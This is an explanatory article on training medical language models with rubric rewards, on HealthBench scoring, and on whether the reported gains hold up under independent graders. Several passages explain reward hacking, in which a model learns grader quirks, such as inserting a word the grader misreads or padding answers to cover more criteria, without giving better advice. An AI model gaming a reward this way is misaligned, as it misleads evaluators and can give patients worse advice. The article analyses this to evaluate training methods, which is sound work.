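# Training medical language models on rubric rewards: which gains transferred

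## What is a rubric reward, and how does HealthBench score an answer?

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that answers with high scores, called rewards, become more likely. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a physician or a language model writes a checklist of criteria for each question, and a separate model scores answers against it. Since 2025, research groups and companies have trained medical assistants this way, and scores have risen sharply on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released that year. But HealthBench also uses checklists to grade answers, so a model that has learned what checklist graders accept can score well without giving better medical advice. Other kinds of tests are needed to tell whether the advice has improved.

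### A checklist in place of an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, or by running the code against test cases, and returning 1 or 0. Multiple-choice medical exams can be scored the same way. This method does not work for medical advice, which has no single correct wording. If a man writes that his chest feels tight and asks whether he should lie down, two physicians might give him quite different replies that are both good. A reply can also be accurate in every sentence and still be inadequate because it does not tell him to call an ambulance.

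An older workaround is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models need many comparisons and tend to overfit surface features like length and formatting. A rubric splits the judgement into smaller ones. Each criterion describes one property of an answer and carries a weight, positive for wanted content and negative for unwanted content. A language model grades each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines these verdicts into one number, the rubric reward. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer key is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion ("matches the known answer") and a weight of 1.

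Rubric scores are less certain because a model's judgment replaces an exact comparison, and even physicians disagree with one another about many criteria. Cost also matters because training needs an enormous number of these judgments. A careful evaluation sends the grader one criterion at a time, which means ten or twenty calls for a single answer. Training runs often use fewer calls. The grader in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) handles three criteria per call, while Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, send the whole rubric at once.

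### Two ways to add up the verdicts

Let E be the net points an answer earns, P the positive points available, and N the combined size of the penalties. HealthBench divides the points earned by the positive points available:

HealthBench score = E / P

The two-sided formula also gives credit for every penalty the answer avoids:

Two-sided score = (E + N) / (P + N)

Mahmoud and colleagues train with the two-sided form, as does the Chinese company Baichuan, whose technical report *Baichuan-M3* (2026) sets weights between −10 and 10. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by phrasing each pitfall positively ("avoids misinformation") and taking a plain weighted average. They also tried a looser method, in which the grader sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10 without using a formula to weigh the criteria.

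A rubric for the man with the tight chest might have four criteria: +10 if the answer urges emergency care, +5 if it asks when the symptoms began, +3 if it suggests rest, and −6 if it recommends a drug he does not need. Here P is 18 and N is 6.

| Answer | Criteria it meets | HealthBench score | Two-sided score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urges emergency care | 10/18 = 0.56 | 16/24 = 0.67 | 0.93 |
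| B | Asks when symptoms began, suggests rest | 8/18 = 0.44 | 14/24 = 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Empty | None | 0/18 = 0 | 6/24 = 0.25 | −1.39 |

Answer B never mentions an emergency but scores nearly as high as A, because points from less important criteria can make up for missing a vital one. The empty answer gets a quarter of the two-sided marks only because it recommends no drug.

A reply that only recommends the drug scores −0.33 by HealthBench's formula and 0 by the two-sided one, lower than an empty reply in both cases. Some training set-ups lose that distinction. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses HealthBench's formula but sets negative scores to zero, so it gives both replies the same reward.

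The two formulas also give different scores for identical answers, so a raw score means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one model on HealthBench both ways, before and after rubric training. The model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 under HealthBench's own formula, a gain of 0.096, and from 0.474 to 0.539 under the two-sided formula, a gain of 0.065.

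### From scores to training: GRPO

The last column of the table comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning and which most rubric training now uses. The model writes several answers to one prompt (8 in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and the grader scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes every token in an answer somewhat more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much a single update can change these probabilities. GRPO uses the group average in place of the second network that PPO, an earlier method, needed to predict how much reward to expect.

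The two-sided scores in the example average 0.50. Their standard deviation is 0.18, calculated over the whole group as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it. Answer A is 0.167 above the average, and dividing that by the standard deviation gives 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.46 for answer B and −1.39 for the empty answer.

HealthBench's formula would have produced the same three advantages. P and N are fixed for a given prompt, so the two-sided score is the HealthBench score rescaled and shifted, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. The choice of formula therefore matters a good deal when reading published scores, but it has almost no effect on what the model learns from a given prompt, provided the scores are not clipped and GRPO still divides by the standard deviation.

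Grader errors do not cancel in this way. Suppose the grader wrongly decides that answer A asked when the symptoms began, perhaps because A used the word "sudden". A's two-sided score jumps to 0.88, and the advantages become 1.20, 0.05 and −1.25. Training now barely reinforces answer B, which did ask. A single error like this is noise, but if the grader makes it every time, thousands of updates will teach the model to write "sudden" and skip the question. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. The pattern predates rubrics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality, and found that quality first rises and then falls as training pushes a learned reward higher.

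### HealthBench

Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10.

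Language models generated most of the conversations. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, warn that such text may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of subject of real patients. They also found that 85% of the conversations are in English, a quarter have 18 words or fewer, and fewer than half name a disease. The topics reflect what people ask about, especially allergic reactions and dehydration, more than what clinics treat.

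Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts below come from the version of *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's open collection of AI evaluations.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good answer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fit the advice to local resources and diseases |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Hedge where the evidence or the case is unclear |
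| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Speak differently to a nurse and a layperson |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notice missing facts and ask for them |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Send urgent cases to care, and only those |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Write notes, summarise records, read laboratory results |
| Response depth | 360 | Give neither too little detail nor too much |

A second set of labels, called axes, applies to individual criteria. Completeness accounts for 39% of criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%.

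Real criteria are more specific than the invented ones above. The appendix to *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints three from a conversation about neck pain caused by looking down at a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on easing the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advising the user to text less and call more. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. Because this penalty is for an omission, a blank reply would score below zero. A sensible answer about screen height and stretching would miss 6 points for not mentioning phone calls, and a model could learn to mention them without getting better at treating neck pain.

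HealthBench's overall score is the average over conversations. A single answer can score below zero, and only the final average is clipped to between 0 and 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's evaluation of its own assistant, describes a procedure that clips each answer's score before averaging. This can only raise the result, and it may raise it a lot on difficult conversations, where negative scores are common.

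OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Consensus contains the 3,671 conversations that have at least one positive criterion from a shared list of 34 behaviours, such as telling the user early on to seek emergency care. At least two physicians had to agree that a behaviour applied to a conversation. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of early 2025 did badly. Models can do badly on a conversation because the medicine is difficult or because its criteria are eccentric, and a low score is not enough to tell which.

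The subsets leave different amounts of room for improvement. In a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, GPT-4o scores 32.0% on the full benchmark, 0.0% on Hard and 88.7% on Consensus. The stronger o3 scores 59.8%, 31.6% and 92.8%. Consensus scores were already close to the maximum, which is one reason developers began advertising their results on Hard.

The default grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and scores change when a different model grades. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On samples of 250 conversations, o3 scored 0.51, down from the published 0.60, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Scores on samples this small vary by about 0.02 either way, and the software also differs, so the grader may not account for the whole gap. But the shifts go in opposite directions and are as large as many of the gains developers report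 from training, so a comparison of scores before and after training needs to use the same grader for both.

### How far a test stands from the reward

When a trained model beats its base model (the same model before rubric training), the significance of that result depends on how much the test has in common with the training reward. The possible tests can be roughly ordered from most to least similar to that reward.

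1. New prompts, same source of rubrics. HealthBench is public, so researchers can train on one part of it and test on the rest. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), a random 4,000 conversations served for training and the other 1,000 for evaluation. A gain here rules out memorised answers. It does not rule out a learned feel for what these particular physicians liked to put in a rubric.

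2. Rubrics by other authors. Gunjal and colleagues trained on criteria that GPT-4o had written and then tested on HealthBench, with its physician-written ones. Habits that pay under only one author's criteria should stop paying. Habits that pay under nearly any rubric, such as covering more ground, will carry over, and so will tricks that work on the grader if the grader stays the same.

3. An outside grader, usually a stronger model from another family. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the prompts, the rubrics and the formula and replace only the grader, with a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whatever gap then opens between the two rewards must come from the verdicts. The panel still works through the same list of criteria, so it cannot notice a fault that no criterion mentions.

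4. Multiple-choice examinations. These have an answer key and need neither rubric nor grader, which makes them hard to game by the same route. They also measure something else. A model could become much better at asking patients the right questions without gaining a point on an examination, so a flat score is weak evidence against the training. A falling score is more worrying, since it suggests lost knowledge.

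5. Rubric-free comparison. A judge sees two answers, one from before training and one from after, and says which is better without seeing any criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also ask their judges for separate ratings of qualities such as factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. This can expose padding or false claims that the rubric never penalised. The judge is usually a language model too, with tastes of its own.

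6. Physicians reading the answers. This comes closest to what the training is for. It is also slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small, and a physician who works from a rubric is in effect back at the third step with a human grader.

The order is a matter of judgement, and real tests often change two things at once, or fewer than they seem to. It helps locate a failure. If a gain appears under the training grader but disappears under an outside grader with the same rubric, the model has learned the training grader's mistakes. If the gain holds under the outside grader but a rubric-free judge still rates the old answers higher, better grading would not have helped, and the problem is more likely to be what the rubric asks for.

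## What did the first open experiments gain, and how independent were their tests?

The first research groups to publish their methods reported large gains on HealthBench, but none of their tests was independent of the training in both rubrics and grader. Two groups trained on rubrics from outside HealthBench but used the same grader for the reward and the test score. Two others used a new grader for the test but had trained on HealthBench's own criteria or on imitations of them.

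### Rubrics as Rewards: new rubrics, same grader

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released *Rubrics as Rewards* in July 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and built a training set called RaR-Medicine from existing collections of reasoning problems. Half of its 20,166 questions are about diagnosis. GPT-4o used a reference answer to write criteria for each question, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The team instructed it to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, and it wrote 7.5 on average, near the minimum.

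One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why the first dose should correct only part of the deficit, and 3 for showing the arithmetic. This is a textbook problem with a definite answer. The material in HealthBench is quite different, because its users more often need to be asked a follow-up question or told to go to hospital.

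Gunjal and colleagues call their weighted average of separate verdicts explicit aggregation, and the single overall rating implicit aggregation. GPT-4o-mini was the grader for both. The explicit version used weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The team also trained models on rewards that used no rubric for the question at hand:

- a rating from 1 to 10 with no guidance
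- a rating from 1 to 10 made by comparing the answer with the reference answer
- a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as "concise and to the point", applied to every question

The model trained with implicit aggregation did best, scoring up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the model trained on unguided ratings. That figure is a relative difference between two trained models, not a gain over the untrained model, though both rubric methods beat that too. The advantage over the model trained by comparison with reference answers was small. This second comparison is fairer because GPT-4o was given the reference answers when it wrote the rubrics. Most of the 31% therefore seems to come from giving the grader access to a good answer, and only a little from breaking that answer into a checklist.

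This test uses rubrics by other authors but has no outside grader, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. The paper's other headline result, a 7% improvement on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond examination, came from a separate model trained on science questions, so it doesn't show whether the medical model's gains transferred.

The choice of training grader also mattered. An appendix compares implicit aggregation, which uses a rubric, with unguided ratings under four graders. Implicit aggregation scored 27.9% against 25.3% for unguided ratings with GPT-4o-mini, 26.7% against 22.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 25.0% against 24.9% with the 14-billion version. The benefit of a rubric thus ranged from almost nothing to 4.7 points, with no clear relation to grader size.

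There is separate evidence that rubrics help graders. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 physician-approved answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each. Graders of every size picked the better answer more reliably when they had a rubric, and small graders benefited most. But this test is easier for graders than training is, because reinforcement learning selects for answers that please the grader, and the worse answers here weren't selected that way.

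### What training on HealthBench itself adds

The same team ran a second experiment much closer to the test. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| How the model learned | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Unguided rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
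| Physicians' own rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, written from reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubric method now beat the unguided rating by 12 points, or 50%. The lead was at most 31% when the training questions came from elsewhere, so some of the benefit depends on using the right kind of conversation for training.

Surprisingly, training on the physicians' rubrics gave the model no clear advantage over training on o3-mini's. The 1.1-point difference in o3-mini's favour is too small to read much into, since what looks like the same set-up scores 35.9% in one of the paper's tables and 37.2% in another. This near-tie counts against the simplest version of the overfitting worry, that the model gained mainly by learning what these particular physicians like to see. If it had, their rubrics should have worked clearly better. The result does not rule out overfitting, because o3-mini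 was working from answers that physicians had approved, and those answers carry the physicians' preferences too. Without those answers, o3-mini's rubrics did little better than a plain comparison with a reference answer.

Training with only the Essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so HealthBench evidently rewards the extra material that the Important and Optional criteria cover. Removing the pitfall criteria, which were machine-written warnings, did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter most.

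### Self-grading: same rubrics, new grader

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (September 2025), a team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset. They made ten passes through these conversations, using the physicians' criteria unchanged, and tested the model on the 1,000 Hard conversations.

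In the first run, a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B graded the training answers one criterion at a time. The score on HealthBench Hard, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.446. The team then replaced the frozen copy with the model being trained, which graded its own answers. This halved the number of GPUs needed, and the score reached 0.500. On the same subset, OpenAI's o3 scores 0.32 and GPT-5 scores 0.462.

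A model that grades itself might become lenient. One of the team's two checks for this used HealthBench's physician verdicts on whether sample answers met particular criteria, measuring how well each grader agreed with them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 before training and 0.675 after the first run, and its agreement did not decline when it began grading itself.

The second check was grading by GPT-4.1, which was stricter than the training grader, Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench Hard, the untrained Qwen3-32B's answers scored 0.288 when graded by Qwen3-32B itself, 0.250 by Kimi-K2 (a much larger open model) and 0.147 by GPT-4.1, about half the training grader's score. A gain that rested only on the training grader's mistakes should have shrunk badly under GPT-4.1, but the GPT-4.1 score more than tripled after training. The best run also used no GPT-4.1 verdicts in training, so the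 model could not have learned directly what GPT-4.1 tends to reward.

The test criteria were not independent, because the same physicians wrote the rubrics for training and testing, with the same scale of weights and the same scoring formula. In the ordering above, this is still a test on new prompts from the same source, improved by an outside grader. The Hard subset makes it tougher than a random split would be, and the result shows that habits learned on easier conversations carried over to difficult ones. It does not show whether they would carry over to another physician's idea of a good answer. The paper names its restriction to HealthBench as its main limitation.

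The answers also grew longer until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens. The self-grading model kept improving after that, so longer answers don't explain all of its gains. Completeness and context awareness rose most, while communication quality fell as the answers became less concise and harder to read.

In a smaller experiment, the team trained on 4,000 synthetic conversations they had made to resemble the HealthBench ones. The model improved, but less than when it trained on the HealthBench conversations themselves. The team attributed this to lower data quality, which may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the model had benefited from training on conversations written by the same people who wrote the test.

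They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates HealthBench's ideal answers. Its score on HealthBench Hard fell from 0.199 to 0.0004, with Kimi-K2 as grader. The team attributes the drop to overfitting and the lack of reasoning steps in the ideal answers. It is still odd that a model trained to imitate approved answers earned almost no points on the physicians' criteria. Imitation came last in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment as well.

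### InfiMed-ORBIT: new conversations, borrowed criteria

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Linus and colleagues (2025) used conversations from outside HealthBench but still drew heavily on HealthBench to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with only 4 billion parameters. Their main training set has 2,082 consultations from three public collections of medical dialogue. Larger runs used about 8,000 and then 28,000.

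None of these consultations came with a rubric, so the team generated one for each:

1. They stored the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset, together with their criteria, in a searchable database. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For each new consultation, the system retrieves the most similar HealthBench conversations and, separately, the most relevant individual criteria. A second model reranks both sets.
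3. A language model (DeepSeek-R1 worked well) reads what the system has retrieved and writes a new rubric for the consultation, with instructions not to copy the examples.

This produced 25,020 criteria for the 2,082 consultations, about 12 each, close to HealthBench's median of 11. Qwen3-30B graded answers during training, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench Hard test. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with the smallest training set, 33.6 with the next and 37.3 with the largest.

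The training conversations therefore don't come from HealthBench, but every rubric is modeled on HealthBench criteria. ClinAlign, a later project that trains on physician-checked rubrics, objects that this invites overfitting to the benchmark. The third version of *InfiMed-ORBIT* partly addresses the objection by excluding all Hard conversations from the database and filtering the generated rubrics for wording or meaning too close to the test. These steps guard against leaked test items, but the rubrics still resemble HealthBench's by design, because the retrieved examples show the generator what a HealthBench physician would ask for. The test's independence therefore falls somewhere between that of a test whose rubrics share a source with the training rubrics and that of a test whose rubrics have other authors, though it also uses an outside grader.

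A useful control would be to generate rubrics for the same 2,082 consultations without any HealthBench examples. The team's second benchmark, InfoBench, doesn't replace this control. It tests instruction following, and the team again took the seed examples from the benchmark's easy half and tested on its hard half. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on InfoBench rose from 42.0 to 82.9.

The breakdown by type of criterion gives a better idea of what the model learned.

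| Type of criterion | Before training | 2,082 consultations | 28,000 consultations | GPT-4.1, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 | 0 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 70.6 |
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 | 13.2 |

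By these figures, a 4-billion-parameter model scores nearly three times as high as GPT-4.1, the model that grades it. Some of that lead comes from how OpenAI chose the Hard conversations, and most of the rest comes from completeness and context awareness. The lead in accuracy is much smaller, and in communication quality the trained model scores far below GPT-4.1 and worse than it did before training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a gain concentrated in completeness when rubric-free judges came to prefer the untrained model. The 14-point gain in accuracy is the most encouraging result in the table, although it also depends on GPT-4.1's grading.

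Scores also rose unevenly across themes, with larger gains on those closest to the consultations the model was trained on. The largest training set raised the score for emergency referrals from 9.3 to 51.6 and for context seeking from 8.5 to 50.5, but for health data tasks only from 0 to 10.8.

The size of the gain also depended on which outside grader measured it. For their ablations, Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It gave the untrained model 7.2, almost the same score as GPT-4.1 did. But it gave the model trained on all 2,082 consultations 20.2, compared with 27.5 from GPT-4.1 for training on the same data. If both scores are for the same model, changing the grader removed more than a third of the gain. The improvement is still large, but knowing that it held up under an outside grader is less informative without knowing which grader was used.

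### Heart questions: a narrower test of the same kind

RaR-Medicine is public, and other groups have trained on it. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on RaR-Medicine's heart-related questions, using a single workstation GPU. The model first learned to imitate the reference answers to half of the questions, with reasoning added by another model. The other half served as prompts for GRPO. On 500 heart-related HealthBench conversations, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.320–0.402 and 0.460–0.546, do not overlap.

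As in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, the training and test rubrics have different authors, but the same model grades answers in both training and testing. Here that model is GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the models tested. It scored 0.508, so the finding that the small model nearly matched it depends on GPT-OSS-120B's grading of its own answers.

"Accuracy" here is the share of the 500 conversations that the evaluation counts as correct, so it cannot be compared with the HealthBench score. The paper also reports that F1, another common measure of classification, rose from 0.532 to 0.668. This adds no evidence beyond the accuracy figures, because every F1 value in the results table equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, as happens when a test contains no true negatives.

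The starting score was also low because Qwen3-14B-Base does not reliably produce the answer format that the evaluation requires, a problem that has little to do with medicine. The imitation stage is meant to teach that format, so the gain from 0.362 to 0.502 combines imitation, formatting and rubric training. Comparing reward functions better isolates the effect of the reward, since every version went through the imitation stage first. Explicit aggregation as Gunjal and colleagues defined it reached 0.396 and implicit aggregation reached 0.412, while two new rewards reached 0.498 and 0.502.

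Ahmadi and colleagues credit part of that lead to a bonus for long rubrics. The better of their two rewards is

reward = 20 × s^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) / log 26)

where n is the number of criteria and s is the share of positive points earned minus half the share of penalties incurred, with a floor of zero. They argue that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting 5 of 5 and should drive a larger update. But n is the same for all six answers that the model writes to a prompt. With 18 criteria, the bracket multiplies all six rewards by about 1.18, and GRPO's normalisation removes that factor along with the 20. The bonus cannot explain the gain, and the second reward, which has no such bonus, did just as well.

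The handling of penalties is a more plausible cause. GPT-4o wrote many RaR-Medicine pitfalls as faults with negative weights, such as "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Explicit aggregation gives pitfalls a positive weight, so it works only if someone first rewords them to describe good behavior. If the comparison run kept the original wording, it rewarded the model for leaving out warnings. The two new rewards subtract points for the same criteria, so they would not have had this problem.

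The table sets out what each HealthBench test had in common with the training before it.

| Study | Conversations | Criteria | Grader | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, trained on RaR-Medicine | Different source | Different authors | Same | Up to 31% above training on unguided ratings |
| Gunjal and colleagues, trained on HealthBench | Same source | Same physicians, or o3-mini working from approved answers | Same | 34.8% or 35.9%, against 23.9% with unguided ratings |
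| *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* | Same source, harder cases | Same physicians | Different | 0.147 to 0.500 on Hard |
| Wang and colleagues | Different source | Model-written, with HealthBench criteria as examples | Different | 7.0 to 37.3 on Hard |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Different source | Different authors | Same | Accuracy 0.362 to 0.502 on heart questions |

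## How was Baichuan-M2 trained, and where did its gains appear?

Baichuan applied rubric training on a much larger scale than these research groups, and it wrote its own rubrics instead of borrowing HealthBench's. The company launched Baichuan-M2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in August 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI*), and published a full account of the training in September. M2 scored higher on HealthBench than any other open model Baichuan compared it with. But only two of its five training stages used rubrics, and Baichuan did not compare the finished model with one that skipped those two, so it is hard to tell how much of M2's performance comes from the rubrics.

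### A simulated patient

Doctors have to work out what to ask because patients leave things out. A model cannot learn this from written questions that supply all the facts, so Baichuan built a patient simulator. Its cases come from medical records with the names removed, and the team balanced them by specialty, age, sex, other illnesses and how common the disease is.

The patient simulator has three modules. The first writes the patient's replies, using a personality based on the Myers-Briggs types. The second checks each reply against the medical record, so that the patient neither contradicts the case nor volunteers facts the doctor hasn't asked about. The third determines when the consultation is over. Without the check on volunteered facts, the patient could recite the whole record at the first question, and the model would gain nothing in training by asking better ones.

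The simulator still sometimes repeated itself, let a conversation run on too long, or started acting as the doctor. Baichuan filtered these conversations and trained only on the fragments that made sense.

### A model that writes the rubrics

The rubric generator is a language model that reads a question or the conversation so far and writes criteria for the next answer. The criteria cover diagnosis, logic of questioning, treatment, empathy, ethics and safety, citation of evidence, and clarity. Medical experts weighted criteria from −10 to 10, the range HealthBench also uses, and the generator produces rubrics in the same format.

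Baichuan checked the generator against experts on 100 cases and reports 92.7% agreement. GPT-4.1 did the matching by dimension, a broad aspect of an answer such as accuracy or completeness. Baichuan lists eight dimensions across the whole system. Two rubrics can therefore match because both cover the safety of a treatment, even if one has a criterion about a drug interaction and the other about the dose. The 92.7% is good evidence that the generator covers the right dimensions, but much weaker evidence that it writes the right criteria or weights them sensibly, and the reward depends on both.

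### Five stages of training

| Stage | Material | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Medical texts, general texts and mathematics, in the ratio 2:2:1 | Predicting the text, while staying close to the original model outside medicine |
| Fine-tuning | 2 million examples, about 20% of them medical | Imitating worked answers |
| Rule-based reinforcement learning | Mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical questions with one right answer | An answer key |
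| Rubric-based reinforcement learning | Open-ended medical questions | The rubric reward, plus a bonus for brevity |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Fragments of conversations with the simulated patient | A rubric written for that point in the conversation |

The first two stages taught M2 much that could later be mistaken for an effect of rubrics. For mid-training, Baichuan rewrote textbooks, treatment guidelines, drug databases and patient records to make them clearer, and inserted "thinking notes" that explain the reasoning behind difficult passages. For fine-tuning, it used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to generate most of the step-by-step reasoning in the examples. Those examples also included simulated consultations between a doctor model and a patient model, so M2 was trained on examples of questioning patients before rubrics rewarded it for doing so.

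In the rule-based stage, Baichuan kept only questions with a single definite answer, on which advanced models agreed with the answer key. It also dropped questions that needed no reasoning and those that were too easy or too hard for the fine-tuned model. After this stage, the model did notably better on SuperGPQA and MedXpertQA, two difficult exams, and about the same on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Baichuan gives no figures for these changes, but says the model improved more at working through complex cases than at recalling medical facts. These gains came before rubric training began, and Baichuan reports no medical exam scores for the finished model, so we can't tell from its results whether the later stages improved or weakened the model's medical knowledge.

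### Grading the answers

During rubric training, a language model grades each answer one criterion at a time. Baichuan found that this grader often misread criteria with negative weights. For example, a good answer that recommends no drug does not meet the negative criterion "recommends a drug he does not need". But when prompted to judge whether the answer conformed to that criterion, the grader tended to judge whether the answer was good, and could mark the criterion as met. The model being trained would then lose points for a fault it had avoided. To address this, Baichuan wrote separate prompts for positive and negative criteria. With the first, the grader judges whether the answer is acceptable under the criterion, and with the second, whether it is unacceptable.

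To save computation, Baichuan sends all the calls for one answer to the same server. The calls contain the same conversation and differ only in the criterion at the end, so the server can reuse most of its work.

The team also changed GRPO in four ways:

- It removed the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, because the penalty limits how far the reward can rise.
- It raised the upper limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, which keeps the model trying varied answers for longer.
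- It divides the total over an answer's tokens by a fixed maximum length instead of the answer's own length, so a token counts equally in a short answer and a long one.
- It subtracts the group's average score but no longer divides by the standard deviation.

Removing the drift penalty also removes a restraint on a model that has found a flaw in its reward.

Without the division by the standard deviation, the choice of scoring formula affects what the model learns. In the earlier chest-pain example, HealthBench's formula gives answer A, answer B and the empty answer advantages of 0.22, 0.11 and −0.33. The two-sided formula gives 0.17, 0.08 and −0.25, a quarter smaller, because the penalties add 6 points to a denominator of 18. Heavier penalties would shrink the updates further. So if a developer uses the two-sided formula with this version of GRPO, the model learns least from the prompts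 where an answer can do harm in the most ways.

### A bonus for brevity, with two conditions

Baichuan noticed that rubric rewards push a model to "cover everything". Each extra topic might meet another criterion, and padding costs nothing unless a criterion forbids it. The team's remedy was to add a second term to the rubric reward:

Length bonus = 4 / √(length of the answer)

The length is measured in tokens and appears to include the reasoning that M2 writes before its answer, since Baichuan's training objective uses the same symbol for the whole output. The bonus is 0.20 for an output of 400 tokens, 0.10 for 1,600 tokens, and 0.05 for 6,400 tokens. The rubric reward ranges only from 0 to 1, so the bonus is relatively large for short outputs. At several thousand tokens, it hardly changes with length.

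Baichuan gives the bonus for short answers only when the group's P80, a cut-off score, is above a fixed quality threshold and the individual answer scores at least P80. If every answer could earn the bonus, the model could often raise its reward fastest by writing almost nothing.

Baichuan's text defines P80 as the 80th percentile, which would normally be a score that only the top fifth of answers reach, but its formula uses the 0.2 quantile, which about four-fifths of answers reach. Suppose five answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with an illustrative threshold of 0.65. The 0.2 quantile is 0.58, below the threshold, so no answer gets a bonus under the formula. The 80th percentile is 0.82, so the best answer gets one on the usual reading of the text. If every score rises by 0.1, four answers get a bonus under the formula, but still only one does under the text's definition.

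Baichuan probably used the formula. According to the text, an answer must also be in the "top 80th percentile" of its group, which most plausibly means the best 80%. On this reading, the first condition is strict, because nearly the whole group has to be good before length matters. The second excludes only the weakest answers.

The length bonus can therefore give a shorter answer a higher total than a better one. If both pass the gates, an answer that scores 0.80 on the rubric in 400 tokens gets a total of 1.00, while one that scores 0.88 in 1,600 tokens gets 0.98. Training would favor the first, although it met fewer of the criteria. Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the shorter answer omits. An answer can do without a suggestion to keep a food diary but not without a warning about an overdose, yet omitting either lowers the total equally if the two criteria carry the same weight.

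Baichuan tested the bonus by training with and without it. With the bonus, answers became shorter while scores continued to rise. The team measured those scores on a random subset of HealthBench, the benchmark it then used to report M2's results. No HealthBench criterion entered the reward, but the team used HealthBench scores to help decide how the reward worked, so M2's final score is not a fully independent check on the reward. A single decision of this kind usually inflates a score only slightly.

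### Training on pieces of a consultation

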